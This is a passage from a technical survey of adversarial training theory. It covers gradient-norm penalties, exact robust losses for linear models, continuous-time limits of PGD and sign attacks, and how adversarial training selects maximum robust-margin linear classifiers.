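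Small unnormalised attack steps give a penalty of (Kα/2)‖v‖₂², while an attack of fixed radius gives ε‖v‖₂. The derivative of each penalty with respect to ‖v‖₂ measures how strongly it favours a smaller ‖v‖₂. This derivative is Kα‖v‖₂ for the small steps and ε for the fixed radius. With Kα = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, the two are equal at ‖v‖₂ = 5, but at ‖v‖₂ = 1 the first is 0.01 and the second is still 0.05. A fixed-size attack therefore favours reducing ‖v‖₂ just as strongly on examples where the loss is already fairly insensitive. The unsquared norm also has a kink at zero, so it can hold v at exactly zero, as in the regression with one weight.

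Finlay and colleagues identify the unsquared penalty with total variation, a regulariser from image processing, and contrast it with the older Tikhonov regularisation, which squares the gradient. If a function rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a distance s, its slope is 1/s. The slope integrates to 1 for any s, while the squared slope integrates to 1/s. Tikhonov regularisation therefore penalises sharp transitions more than gradual ones, whereas total variation penalises both equally.

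This reading applies to one-step attacks and only to first order. Total variation integrates the gradient over the whole input space, but adversarial training averages it over the training points, so the model can still be steep between them. Finlay and colleagues note that the largest gradient on the training data can grossly underestimate the largest gradient overall.

### Exact formulas for linear models

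For a linear model w · x, a perturbation of radius ε can shift the prediction by up to ε‖w‖∗ in either direction. With squared loss, the worst shift moves the prediction directly away from the target. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, use this to remove the inner maximisation. In terms of the residual r, the robust loss at one example is

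½(|r| + ε‖w‖∗)² = ½r² + ε|r|‖w‖∗ + ½ε²‖w‖∗².

The input gradient is rw, so the first two terms on the right are the first-order expansion and the third is the remainder.

If w = (3, 4), r = 1 and ε = 0.1, the clean loss is 0.5. Under l2 attacks, ‖w‖∗ is 5, so the exact robust loss is ½ · 1.5² = 1.125 and the first-order value is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. Under l-infinity attacks, ‖w‖∗ is 7, so the exact robust loss is ½ · 1.7² = 1.445 and the first-order value is 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2.

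Ribeiro and colleagues extend the argument to any convex loss, for which one of the two extreme shifts is always the worst. For the logistic loss it is the shift that lowers the score of the correct label, so the robust loss becomes

ln(1 + exp(−y w · x + ε‖w‖∗)).

The gradient for l2 attacks, which *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) computes by holding the worst perturbation constant, gives the flow

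dw/dt = average of p · (yx − εw/‖w‖₂), where p = 1/(1 + exp(y w · x − ε‖w‖₂)).

The first term in the bracket moves w towards classifying the example correctly, and the second shortens w. Both are multiplied by p, which is close to 1 for a badly misclassified example and close to 0 for one classified correctly by a large margin.

### Why this is not weight decay

An attack shrinks the weights less when the model fits the data better, whereas the strength of ordinary weight decay does not depend on the fit. For w = (3, 4) and l2 attacks with ε = 0.1, a correctly classified point with a score of 1 has p = 0.38, while a point with a score of 7 has p = 0.0015, so the first point shrinks the weights about 250 times as strongly as the second. If the data remain separable under the perturbation, every p can go to zero as the weights grow, so the penalty cannot stop the growth but does influence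 the direction of the weights.

In regression, each example shrinks the weights with strength ε(|r| + ε‖w‖∗). With the same w and ε, this is 1.05 for a residual of 10, 0.15 for a residual of 1 and 0.05 for a residual of 0. The shrinkage weakens as the fit improves but persists at zero residual, even though the first-order term ε|r|‖w‖∗ is zero there. *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) similarly argues that, in networks, penalising the input gradient of the loss has little or no effect where classification is already good, and proposes penalising the gradients of the network's outputs instead.

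Goodfellow and colleagues point out that, with several classes, l1 weight decay treats each class's output as if an adversary could attack it separately. A single perturbation usually cannot line up with the weight vectors of all the classes, so weight decay overestimates the damage.

Despite these differences, adversarial training and weight decay can give nearly the same solutions. Ribeiro and colleagues fitted a linear model to ten measurements from 442 diabetes patients. As they varied epsilon, l-infinity adversarial training gave almost the same coefficients as Lasso, which adds a multiple of the l1 norm to the squared loss. They prove that the two methods are equivalent when the inputs are centred, the targets are non-negative and the weights are sufficiently small. Under these conditions no residual changes sign, so the average absolute residual, which normally varies the strength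 of the penalty, equals the average target whatever the weights are.

Adversarial training and ridge regression differ more when the model can fit the data exactly. In the example with one data point, adversarial training gives w = 1, a perfect fit, for every epsilon below 1, and switches to w = 0 above 1. Ridge regression, which penalises the squared l2 norm with weight λ, gives w = 1/(1 + λ) and reaches a perfect fit only as λ goes to zero. Ribeiro and colleagues prove more generally that when the data points are linearly independent and there are more parameters than points, the exact fit with the smallest dual norm minimises the robust loss for every epsilon up to a positive threshold.

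The penalty's dependence on the residuals can also be useful, because it makes the penalty grow with the noise in the targets. To guarantee a small prediction error, Lasso needs a penalty weight proportional to this noise, which is usually unknown. In the corresponding bound for l-infinity adversarial training, the required epsilon does not depend on the scale of the noise.

### Operator norms in deep networks

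The derivatives of a deep network's pre-softmax outputs f(x) with respect to its input x form a matrix, the Jacobian J. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, connect one form of adversarial training to an operator norm of J. A ReLU network divides the input space into cells, one for each pattern of active units, and within a cell, f(x + δ) = f(x) + Jδ exactly. The (p, q) operator norm of J is the greatest lq length that Jδ can have when δ has lp length 1. For p = q = 2, this is the largest singular value of J. The norm is data-dependent because J varies from one input to another.

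In their setting, training adds an adversarial term to the ordinary classification loss. This term is the lq distance between the outputs at the clean and perturbed inputs. Within a cell, the distance is the lq length of Jδ, so its maximum over perturbations within the radius ε is ε times the operator norm of J. In the same theorem, they also prove that adversarial training with PGD is equivalent to penalising the operator norm as computed by the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by J and its transpose and rescales it.

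The theorem has four conditions:

- The whole perturbation ball lies within one cell.
- The inner step size goes to infinity, so each step keeps only the newest gradient direction. This is the opposite of the limit that Gu and colleagues take.
- The adversarial term is an lq distance between outputs.
- p and q are each 1, 2 or infinity.

The two methods are equivalent, but neither is guaranteed to find the true maximum. Three of the nine norms are NP-hard to compute, including the one for l-infinity perturbations and l2 distance between outputs.

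The third condition separates this result from ordinary adversarial training, which usually attacks the cross-entropy loss. For that loss, the input gradient is v = Jᵀu, where u is the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs. For example, if J is diagonal with entries 3 and 1, and u = (0, 1), then v has length 1 but the l2 operator norm of J is 3. Also, u shrinks towards zero as the model classifies an example more confidently, so a penalty on v fades, unlike a penalty on the operator norm.

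The distinction helps explain why one-step attacks can be too weak. Roth and colleagues argue that a single gradient step corresponds to one round of the power method, which generally estimates the most sensitive direction poorly. They expect input-gradient penalties to protect too little against iterative attacks for the same reason.

They tested the connection on a seven-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, computing singular values at 200 test images and their perturbed versions. Adversarial training and a direct penalty on the largest singular value both strongly reduced the singular values. A penalty on the weight matrices alone, which ignores the data, had almost no effect. The adversarially trained network also stayed close to linear out to the training radius, well beyond a single cell, while the standard network was much less linear. The approximation therefore fits best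 once training has made the network smoother, and the comparison does not show how well it holds earlier in training.

### Where the first-order picture fails

The expansion worsens as epsilon grows. For w = (3, 4) and a residual of 1, the losses are:

| Epsilon | l2, first-order | l2, exact | l-infinity, first-order | l-infinity, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.550 | 0.551 | 0.570 | 0.572 |
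| 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.125 | 1.200 | 1.445 |
| 0.5 | 3.000 | 6.125 | 4.000 | 10.125 |

The first-order expansion can be inaccurate even when ε is small. In linear regression, the ratio of the remainder to the first-order penalty is ε‖w‖∗/(2|r|), where r is the residual. For l2 attacks with ε = 0.1 and ‖w‖₂ = 5, this ratio is 0.25 when the residual is 1 but 2.5 when it is 0.1. The expansion is therefore least reliable on the points that the model fits best.

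Logistic regression on separable data has a similar problem, because the weights grow without limit. For a confidently classified point, an attack multiplies the loss by about exp(ε‖w‖∗), while the first-order formula gives 1 + ε‖w‖∗. When ε‖w‖∗ reaches 5, these factors are 148 and 6. For any fixed ε, the error becomes arbitrarily large, so the formula cannot be used to determine where the flow ends.

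Curvature in the input causes further errors. To first order, the distance an input must move for the loss to rise by c is c/‖v‖₂. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) adds the second-order term. If the loss has curvature ν along the gradient, the distance becomes

(‖v‖₂/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖v‖₂²) − 1).

For ‖v‖₂ = 1 and c = 1, the first-order distance is 1. Including the curvature ν reduces the distance to 0.73 for ν = 1 and to 0.36 for ν = 10. Two models with the same loss and input gradient can therefore differ greatly in robustness.

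ReLU activations break the assumption that the input gradient changes gradually. For example, if L(x) = max(0, x) and x = −0.05, the input gradient is zero, so the predicted penalty is zero, but an attack with ε = 0.1 raises the loss to 0.05. Near a kink like this, the error can be of order ε rather than ε². If the data are spread out smoothly, only a fraction of order ε lies within ε of any given kink, so the average error can still be of order ε². But a deep network has very many kinks, and training on the penalty alone could make the loss flat at the data points and steep just beside them.

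Experiments on deep networks suggest that the linear approximation holds only over a limited range. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) uses a regulariser that relies on the network being locally linear. The regulariser matched adversarial training with 3-step PGD for perturbations up to 2% of the input's l2 length, and with 40-step PGD up to 1.2%, but did worse at larger radii. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), a direct penalty on the input gradient gave 51.58% accuracy under attack, compared with 56.16% for adversarial training.

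## What path does the attack follow as its steps shrink?

An attack such as PGD takes K steps and then stops, whether or not it has found the worst perturbation. If the model is held fixed and the inner step size α shrinks while K grows, so that Kα stays constant, the input follows a continuous path in the limit. The perturbation keeps its size, whereas in Gu and colleagues' limit K is fixed and the perturbation vanishes. *Adversarial flows* (Weigand, Roith and Burger, 2024) showed that for the sign attack, the input's path is one of steepest ascent in the l-infinity norm.

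### A flow with constant speed

Let u(t) be the input's position at time t, with each attack step taking time α, and let v(u) be the input gradient at u. As α shrinks to zero, plain gradient ascent becomes the flow du/dt = v(u), whose speed depends on the size of the gradient. The sign attack moves every coordinate with a nonzero gradient by α per step, however small that gradient is. For v = (3, 4), the gradient flow has velocity (3, 4) and the sign attack has velocity (1, 1).

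Weigand and colleagues describe the limit of the sign attack as an ∞-curve of maximal slope. Such a curve meets two conditions:

- Its speed, in the chosen norm, is at most 1.
- The loss rises along it at a rate of at least ‖v(u)‖∗, the dual norm of the input gradient at the current point.

The dual norm is also the fastest possible rate of increase at that speed, so the rate is exactly ‖v(u)‖∗. The ∞ in the name is the limiting value of the exponent p that indexes a family of flows, in which p = 2 gives ordinary gradient flow. It does not refer to the l-infinity norm.

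The loss L(u) = −u²/2 has its maximum at 0. Starting from u = 1, gradient flow follows u = e^(−t), which approaches the maximum but never reaches it. The curve of maximal slope from the same point moves at speed 1, reaches the maximum at time 1 and stops there.

For a smooth loss, the two conditions are equivalent to a differential inclusion:

du/dt ∈ argmax over ‖z‖ ≤ 1 of z · v(u).

The velocity must be one of the unit-size moves that raise the linearised loss most. In the l-infinity norm, a coordinate has velocity 1 if its gradient is positive, −1 if it is negative, and any value from −1 to 1 if it is zero. In the l2 norm, the only choice is v/‖v‖₂ when the gradient v is nonzero. An explicit Euler step follows an allowed velocity from the current point u for a time α. In the l-infinity norm, this gives the iterated sign attack, u + α · sign(v(u)). FGSM is a single Euler step of length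 epsilon.

Integrating the rate of ascent gives the total rise in loss by time ε:

L(u(ε)) − L(x) = ∫₀^ε ‖v(u(t))‖∗ dt.

The first-order penalty ε‖v‖∗ equals the increase in loss if the gradient keeps its initial value along the whole path. In the linear regression example with w = (3, 4), a residual of 1 and ε = 0.1, the l-infinity attack increases the residual to 1 + 7t at time t, so the loss rises at the rate 7(1 + 7t). Integrating this rate from t = 0 to t = 0.1 gives an increase of 0.945, from 0.5 to the exact robust loss of 1.445. The first-order value is 1.2.

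### Why the iterates converge

The proof compares the sign attack with the minimising-movement scheme, which takes more computation. At each step, this scheme searches the box of points within α of the current one and moves to the point with the highest loss. (The name comes from minimising the negative of the loss.) The sign attack moves to the point in the same box where the linear approximation of the loss is highest, which is a corner.

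If the input gradient is Lipschitz continuous (it changes at a bounded rate), the linear approximation has an error of at most order α² per step. The attack takes T/α steps over a total time T, so the accumulated error is of order α and vanishes as α goes to zero. Because the iterates also move at bounded speed, a standard compactness argument shows that their paths converge to a curve along some sequence of shrinking step sizes. This curve keeps the same speed bound and rate of ascent.

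If T = ε, the attack cannot leave the allowed region, and the result holds for any lp norm with the matching normalised gradient step. In practice, attacks often run for longer and rely on projection to stay inside. Weigand and colleagues extend the result to this case only for l-infinity, where projection clips each coordinate separately. Clipping the best corner of the small box therefore gives the best point in the overlap of that box and the allowed region. In the limit, a coordinate that reaches the boundary stays there while its gradient points outwards, and the other coordinates keep moving.

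Projection is less efficient with l2 limits. Suppose the allowed region is the unit disc, the current point is (1, 0), the gradient has unit length and points along (1, 1), and the step size α is 0.5. A normalised gradient step followed by projection ends at about (0.97, 0.25) and raises the linearised loss by 0.16. The best allowed point within α of the current point is about (0.88, 0.48), which raises it by 0.25. For small α, the projected attack slides along the boundary in the direction of steepest ascent, but more slowly than a curve of maximal slope.

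### More than one curve

The theorem guarantees convergence only along a subsequence of step sizes. If only one curve of maximal slope leaves the starting point, the whole sequence converges to it, but in the l-infinity norm there can be several. Weigand and colleagues give the example of a loss that depends only on the first of two coordinates. Its gradient in the second coordinate is zero, so that coordinate may move freely, and (t, 0) and (t, t) are both curves of maximal slope from the origin.

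The loss is the same along both curves in that example, but it can differ in others. Take L = x₁ + max(0, x₂)², which has a Lipschitz continuous gradient, and start at the origin. The partial derivative of L with respect to x₂ is zero there, so the sign attack never moves x₂ and follows (t, 0). The minimising-movement scheme moves to the corner of each box and follows (t, t). Both paths are curves of maximal slope, but at ε = 0.1 the first raises the loss by 0.1 and the second by 0.11. So the two schemes can have different limits, and a curve of maximal slope need not end at the worst perturbation.

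### The two-dimensional experiment

Weigand and colleagues compared the schemes on a small ReLU network trained to separate two interlocking crescents, formed by 1,000 points in two dimensions. They attacked the point (0.1, 0.55), near the decision boundary, where the network's output was about 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. The radius was 0.2 and the step sizes were 0.2, 0.1, 0.02 and 0.001. At the largest step the sign attack is FGSM, and at the smallest it takes 200 steps to cover the radius. For the minimising-movement scheme, they searched each box with 30 interacting particles instead of gradients, to avoid getting stuck at a local maximum.

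The theorem does not cover ReLU networks because their gradients are discontinuous, so the researchers repeated the experiment with GeLU, a smooth activation. They also measured the largest l-infinity distance between the two schemes' paths, averaged over 50 starting points for each step size. This distance went to zero for both networks as the steps shrank, and faster for GeLU, though the theory does not predict a rate.

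They suspect that the slower convergence for ReLU comes from the minimising-movement scheme, and illustrate this with the loss x₂ + max(x₁, 0.1). At the origin, the loss has zero gradient in x₁, so the sign attack moves only x₂. If the scheme's search box has a radius greater than 0.1, it extends past the kink at x₁ = 0.1, where raising x₁ also raises the loss. The scheme therefore jumps to the corner of the box and then keeps increasing both coordinates.

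The experiment supports the claim that the two discretisations usually agree when the steps are small. It does not measure how far either is from the true curve, which is not available numerically. Because its inputs are two-dimensional, it also gives little indication of how small the steps must be for images.

### Moving the whole data distribution

Adversarial training attacks every example, so Weigand and colleagues also follow the data distribution μ as a whole. They define the distance D between two distributions as the smallest r for which one can be rearranged into the other without moving any mass further than r. Mass may not change its label. Apart from this rule about labels, D is the ∞-Wasserstein distance from optimal transport, the theory of moving mass at least cost. They prove that

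average over μ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] = max over μ′ with D(μ, μ′) ≤ ε of [ average over μ′ of L ].

The left side is the robust loss. The two sides agree because D limits how far each bit of mass can move, so the adversary does best by moving every point to its own worst perturbation. The more common 2-Wasserstein distance limits the root-mean-square displacement instead, so an adversary could move a few points much further than the rest. For example, moving 1% of the mass by a distance of 1 gives a 2-Wasserstein distance of only 0.1, but a D of 1.

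A path of distributions can be a curve of maximal slope, with D as the distance and the average loss as the quantity to raise. Weigand and colleagues prove that a path is such a curve exactly when almost every data point follows the differential inclusion with its label fixed. The average loss then rises at a rate equal to the average of ‖v‖∗ over the current distribution. At time zero, this rate is the average that epsilon multiplies in the first-order penalty.

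Stopping at time ε keeps every point within the radius. An earlier method by Zheng, Chen and Ren, which Weigand and colleagues discuss, follows a 2-Wasserstein gradient flow instead. In that flow, points with larger gradients move faster, so the stopping time has to be small enough to keep every point within the radius.

The equation above is exact, but a curve of maximal slope can stop at a local maximum even when a higher one lies within the radius. The two coincide in simple cases such as linear models. Weigand and colleagues say that these curves characterise the inner problem of adversarial training, which is too strong if they mean that the curves solve it.

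### Ordinary gradient flow in input space

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses ordinary gradient flow, without normalising the speed, to sketch a proof that adversarial examples exist close to the inputs of random convolutional networks. The proof uses two constants, a and C, which may depend on the architecture. With high probability, the network's output is at most a in absolute value, its input gradient has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance 2a/C of the input. The gradient therefore keeps a length of at least 2C/3 there. Following it for a distance 2a/C changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is enough to flip its sign.

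Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, use the flow to argue that the best attack is a piecewise smooth function of the input, which a ReLU network can approximate to any accuracy. Each input flows to a critical point of the loss, so the input space divides into regions according to where the flow ends. FGSM is the special case in which the function is piecewise constant. Adversarial training then becomes a game between an attacking network and a defending one. Once trained, the attacking network can attack a new input without further gradient computations.

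To keep the attack within the radius, they project the velocity onto the boundary of the allowed region. For l-infinity attacks, this means a coordinate stops when it reaches the boundary. In their equation it stays there even if its gradient later points back inside, so the flow can end at a point that is not a local maximum. Clipping, as in PGD, would let the coordinate return. The flow can also stop at saddle points, so Haldar and Song modify it to avoid them.

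### From the attack to the parameters

All these flows keep θ fixed, so they cannot by themselves determine which parameters training selects. For example, in the model f(x) = abx, a = b = 2 and a = 1, b = 4 give the same function and so the same attack from every input. Training can still lead to one rather than the other, because the finite-step correction that Barrett and Dherin studied favours a smaller a² + b².

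Knowing where the attack can end may not determine the next training step, because when several curves leave the same input, they can end at different perturbations, each with its own parameter gradient. In *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, Bungert and Schmitt (2026) consider it too strong to assume a unique worst perturbation in most real situations.

In *How to beat a Bayesian adversary*, Ding, Jin and colleagues (2025) instead let the attack and the parameters evolve together. Their adversary samples δ from the allowed ball, with probability density proportional to exp(γL(θ, x + δ, y)), rather than maximising the loss. A small γ gives nearly uniform noise. As γ goes to infinity, the samples concentrate on the worst perturbations, which recovers the original min-max problem. For instance, if a one-dimensional loss has slope 5 and ε = 0.1, the worst perturbation raises the loss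 by 0.5, while sampled perturbations raise it on average by 0.08 for γ = 1, 0.40 for γ = 10 and 0.49 for γ = 100.

Training minimises the average loss F(θ) under this sampling. For a single example, its gradient is

∇F = E[∇L] + γ · Cov(L, ∇L),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ, and the mean and covariance are over the sampled perturbations. The covariance term appears because a change in θ also changes which perturbations are likely. With an exact maximiser, Danskin's theorem makes this effect vanish to first order, but with sampling at finite γ it generally remains.

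Sampling afresh for each value of θ would be expensive. Ding and colleagues therefore propose Abram, a system of N particles that each carry a perturbation and move according to

dδᵢ = γ∇ₓL(θ, x + δᵢ, y) dt + √2 dWᵢ,

reflecting off the boundary of the ball. The Wᵢ are independent Brownian motions, whose noise can carry a particle away from a local maximum. Meanwhile, θ follows the gradient flow of F, with averages over the particles in place of the exact mean and covariance. Standard adversarial training finishes an attack before each update, whereas here both move continuously.

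As N goes to infinity, Abram converges to a McKean–Vlasov equation, a stochastic differential equation whose coefficients depend on the distribution of its own solution. Ding and colleagues give conditions under which its solution converges exponentially fast to the minimiser of F. At finite γ, that minimiser may not minimise the robust loss.

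## Which linear classifier does adversarial training select?

For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation has an exact formula. The weights that training selects depend on how the perturbation radius epsilon compares with the margin of the training data. If some linear classifier labels every training point correctly even under the worst perturbation, the robust loss has no finite minimiser, so the weights grow without limit and gradient descent determines their direction. At larger radii, the loss has a finite minimiser, and the induced penalty determines where it lies.

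### When the robust loss has a finite minimiser

Let γ be the largest margin that a linear classifier can have in the norm of the attack:

γ = max over ‖w‖∗ = 1 of [ smallest y w · x in the training data ].

An attack of radius ε lowers every score by ε‖w‖∗. If ε < γ, the best classifier keeps a positive score on every attacked point, so no finite w minimises the loss, as in standard training on separable data. If ε > γ, every nonzero w gives at least one attacked point a negative score. Scaling up w makes that score more negative, so the loss has a finite minimiser.

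Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, state both cases. They add that the finite minimiser also minimises the ordinary loss plus some multiple of ‖w‖∗. Their loss is exp(−y w · x), for which the multiple is easy to find. The attack multiplies the loss at each point by exp(ε‖w‖∗), so the robust loss is exp(ε‖w‖∗) · g(w), where g is the average ordinary loss. Setting the gradient of its logarithm to zero and multiplying by g gives

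∇g + εg · ∇‖w‖∗ = 0.

The multiple is therefore ε times the ordinary loss at the minimiser.

Suppose the inputs are 1 and 3, both with label +1, so that γ = 1. When w is positive, an attack of radius ε = 1.5 moves them to −0.5 and 1.5, and the robust logistic loss is smallest at w = 0.91. When ε ≥ 2, the minimiser is w = 0, so the model's output doesn't depend on its input. Li and colleagues describe the minimiser as unique, but l-infinity attacks can leave ties. If a second feature duplicates the first, any two non-negative weights that sum to 0.91 minimise the robust loss.

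### The largest robust margin

When ε < γ, Li and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges in direction to the classifier with the largest robust margin, which solves

max over ‖w‖₂ = 1 of [ smallest y w · x − ε‖w‖∗ ].

The reason is the same as in standard training, with the attacked points replacing the original ones. The limiting direction is a non-negative combination of the attacked points with the lowest scores.

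The l2 norm in this formula comes from gradient descent, and other optimisers give other norms. The dual norm comes from the attack. Under l2 attacks the two norms are the same, so the attack lowers the margin of every candidate by exactly ε, and adversarial training converges to the ordinary maximum-margin classifier, as standard training does. Under l-infinity attacks the subtracted term is ε‖w‖₁, which is larger when the weight is spread over many features. As ε rises from 0 to γ, the selected classifier changes from the one with the largest l2 margin to the one with the largest margin in the norm of the attack.

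Feng and Paudice give an example with two points, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both with label +1, and an l-infinity attack of radius 1/4. Standard training tends to the direction of the first point, (2, 1)/√5, which gives the points scores of 0.559 and 0.671. The l1 norm of this direction is 1.342, so the attack lowers each score by 0.335 and leaves a robust margin of 0.224.

The direction (1, 0) scores only 0.5 on both points, but the attack removes only 0.25, so the robust margin is 0.25. No direction does better. For non-negative weights, the attacked score of the first point is

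w₁/2 + w₂/4 − (w₁ + w₂)/4 = w₁/4,

which is at most 1/4 when w has length 1, and a negative weight only lowers it. The second feature of the first point is no larger than epsilon, so the adversary can cancel it completely. Adversarial training therefore tends to (1, 0) and drops the second feature, even though that feature is positive for both points.

At a smaller radius, the classifier still uses the feature but gives it less weight. For ε = 0.1, the selected direction is proportional to (0.4, 0.15), which is the first point with 0.1 subtracted from each coordinate.

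Li and colleagues also ran l-infinity adversarial training on four points in the plane. For their data and radius, the predicted direction was (0, 1), which is also the ordinary maximum-margin direction, so their experiment could not show that the attack changes the limit.

### Speed under l2 attacks

Under l2 attacks, adversarial training can reach the shared limit sooner than standard training, because the attack makes the weights grow longer. Take a single data point at distance γ from the origin and the exponential loss. If w points towards it and has length ℓ, gradient flow gives

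dℓ/dt = (γ − ε) · exp(−(γ − ε)ℓ), so ℓ(t) = ln(1 + (γ − ε)²t)/(γ − ε) when ℓ(0) = 0.

For γ = 1 and t = 1,000,000, the length of w is 13.8 without an attack and 92 with ε = 0.9. With more data points, w also has a component perpendicular to the maximum-margin direction. Li and colleagues prove that this component stays bounded if the support vectors span the input space. The error in direction is roughly the perpendicular component divided by the length of w, so a longer w means a smaller error.

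For any fixed ε < γ, however, the length still grows only logarithmically, and the error falls like 1/ln t. To get the faster rate that Li and colleagues report, about 1/√T after T steps, ε must be chosen according to T so that the gap γ − ε shrinks like 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors. In the single-point formula, the length is greatest, at about 0.8√T, when the gap is about 2/√T. With γ = 1 and a million steps, that gap corresponds to ε = 0.998. Their theorem also assumes inputs of length at most 1 and a sufficiently small step size.

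These conditions make the rate hard to use because practitioners rarely know the margin of their data precisely. If the radius exceeds the margin, the weights stop growing and the solution is no longer a maximum-margin classifier. A smaller radius can still help. On the same four points, where γ = 1, Li and colleagues used ε = 0.95 and found that over 25,000 steps the direction converged much faster than with standard training.

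*Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* instead studies how many steps gradient descent needs to reach an l2 margin of ε. The number is polynomial in 1/(γ − ε) with adversarial training but can be exponential with standard training. When γ − ε = 0.05, exp(1/0.05) is about 500 million, whereas a quadratic count would be 400, ignoring constants.

This advantage comes mainly from the objective. If the average robust logistic loss over n training points is below (ln 2)/n, then the loss at each attacked point is below ln 2. Every attacked point is therefore classified correctly, so the margin exceeds ε. Any method that lowers the robust loss this far has the same guarantee. The implicit bias of gradient descent accounts for the further increase in the margin from ε towards γ.

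Training on adversarial examples does not by itself guarantee this speed. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* also considers a method that, in each round, picks an arbitrary classifier separating the original data and all earlier adversarial examples. In the worst case, the margin of these classifiers stays small for a number of rounds exponential in the dimension.

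### The same limit for any constant step size

For attacks in other norms, Li and colleagues prove that one minus the cosine of the angle between the classifier's direction and its limit is at most of order 1/ln t, so the distance between the two unit vectors is at most of order 1/√(ln t). According to Feng and Paudice, this result needs a step size that shrinks exponentially with the square root of the input dimension d. For a CIFAR-10 image, exp(−√d) is about 10⁻²⁴.

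Feng and Paudice remove this restriction for l-infinity attacks that leave the data separable. They prove that gradient descent with any constant step size η converges to the same direction, with an error of at most order ln ln t/ln t after t steps, although large steps can make the robust loss rise along the way. Selection of the largest robust margin is therefore an implicit bias, not an effect of finite step size.

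Their proof splits the weights after t steps into two parts,

wₜ = vₜu + rₜ,

where u is the unit vector with the largest robust margin, m is that margin, and the remainder rₜ is perpendicular to u. The error in direction is at most 2‖rₜ‖₂/vₜ, so it is enough to show that vₜ grows faster than rₜ.

For vₜ, recall that u is a non-negative combination of attacked support vectors. Because rₜ is perpendicular to u, it cannot raise the scores of all of them at once. At least one training point therefore has a worst-case score of at most mvₜ. Under the logistic loss, its weight in the gradient is at least ½exp(−mvₜ). Each attacked point also has a component of at least m along u, so

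vₜ₊₁ − vₜ ≥ (ηm/2) · exp(−mvₜ), and hence vₜ ≥ (1/m) · ln(1 + ηm²t/2).

To bound rₜ, Feng and Paudice compare the weights with a reference point w̃. Since the robust loss R is convex, one step changes the squared distance to w̃ by at most

2η[R(w̃) − R(wₜ)] + ‖wₜ₊₁ − wₜ‖₂².

The squared step lengths have a finite sum for every η. If the reference point moves out along u so that its loss falls like 1/t, the loss terms add up to order ln t and the remainder is at most of order √(ln t), which gives the older rate. The newer proof adds to the reference point a perpendicular component of order ln ln t, which lowers its loss almost as far as any perpendicular component can. After an initial stretch that the older bound covers, the loss differences then have a bounded sum, so the remainder is at most of order ln ln t.

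### How far away the limit can be

The two-point example attains this rate, so no faster rate can hold for every data set. Once both weights are positive, the attacked points are (1/4, 0) and (1/4, 1/4). If the loss is the sum over the two points, the gradient flow is

dw₁/dt = (p₁ + p₂)/4 and dw₂/dt = p₂/4,

where p₁ = 1/(1 + exp(w₁/4)) and p₂ = 1/(1 + exp((w₁ + w₂)/4)).

Neither weight ever shrinks. The first grows like 4 ln t, which makes p₂ fall roughly in proportion to exp(−w₂/4)/t, so the second grows like 4 ln ln t. Adversarial training drops the second feature only in the sense that its weight becomes negligible relative to the first weight. Solving the equations numerically from w = 0 gives the values below. The last column is the size of the largest l-infinity attack under which the classifier still gets both points right.

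| Time t | w₁ | w₂ | w₂/w₁ | Robust margin at ε = 1/4 | Largest attack withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 17.5 | 5.7 | 0.32 | 0.238 | 0.439 |
| 10⁶ | 44.6 | 9.2 | 0.21 | 0.245 | 0.457 |
| 10⁹ | 72.1 | 11.2 | 0.16 | 0.247 | 0.466 |
| Limit | ∞ | ∞ | 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Limit of standard training | ∞ | ∞ | 0.50 | 0.224 | 0.417 |

With step size η, gradient descent takes t/η steps to cover time t. At time 10⁶, the second weight is still a fifth of the first, and the ratio does not fall to 0.05 until about t = 10⁴⁰. After a realistic run, the classifier would therefore still use a feature that, according to the theorem, eventually stops mattering.

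The robust margin is already within 5% of its limit at time 1,000, because its shortfall depends on the square of the ratio. But the largest attack the classifier can withstand is only about halfway between its limits under standard and adversarial training at time 10⁶.

Training converges unusually slowly in this example because the second feature of the first point equals epsilon. With a radius of 0.3 instead, the attacked points are (0.2, −0.05) and (0.2, 0.2), which push the second weight in opposite directions. The second weight then levels off at about 5.5, and the error in direction falls like 1/ln t, the usual rate for standard training.

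### Faster optimisation

Progress is slow largely because the gradient vanishes along with the loss. Dividing the velocity of the flow by the current robust loss compensates for this without changing the path. In the two-point example, the ratio would fall to 0.05 at a time of about 1,400 instead of 10⁴⁰.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods*, analyse adversarial training in discrete steps, with a step size inversely proportional to the robust loss. They use the exponential loss and measure the attack in an lₛ norm (the s-th root of the sum of the absolute entries raised to the power s). For 1 < s ≤ 2, the robust margin comes within order 1/T of its maximum after T steps. With Nesterov acceleration, a form of momentum, the gap shrinks like 1/T² for the same values of s and like 1/T for finite s above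 2. Their bounds on the error in direction are the square roots of these rates, for example 1/√T where the margin gap is 1/T.

The theorems of Wang and colleagues do not cover l1 or l-infinity attacks, although l-infinity attacks are the most common in practice. For s up to 2, the proof for the unaccelerated method relies on the set of allowed perturbations being curved everywhere, whereas l1 and l-infinity balls have flat faces. The theorems also require the attack radius ε to be less than half the radius at which the ordinary maximum-margin classifier first fails, or less than a third with acceleration. For l2 attacks, this means ε < γ/2 or ε < γ/3, which excludes the radii close to γ that Li and colleagues need for their faster rate.

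## What do the exact dynamics look like in linear regression?

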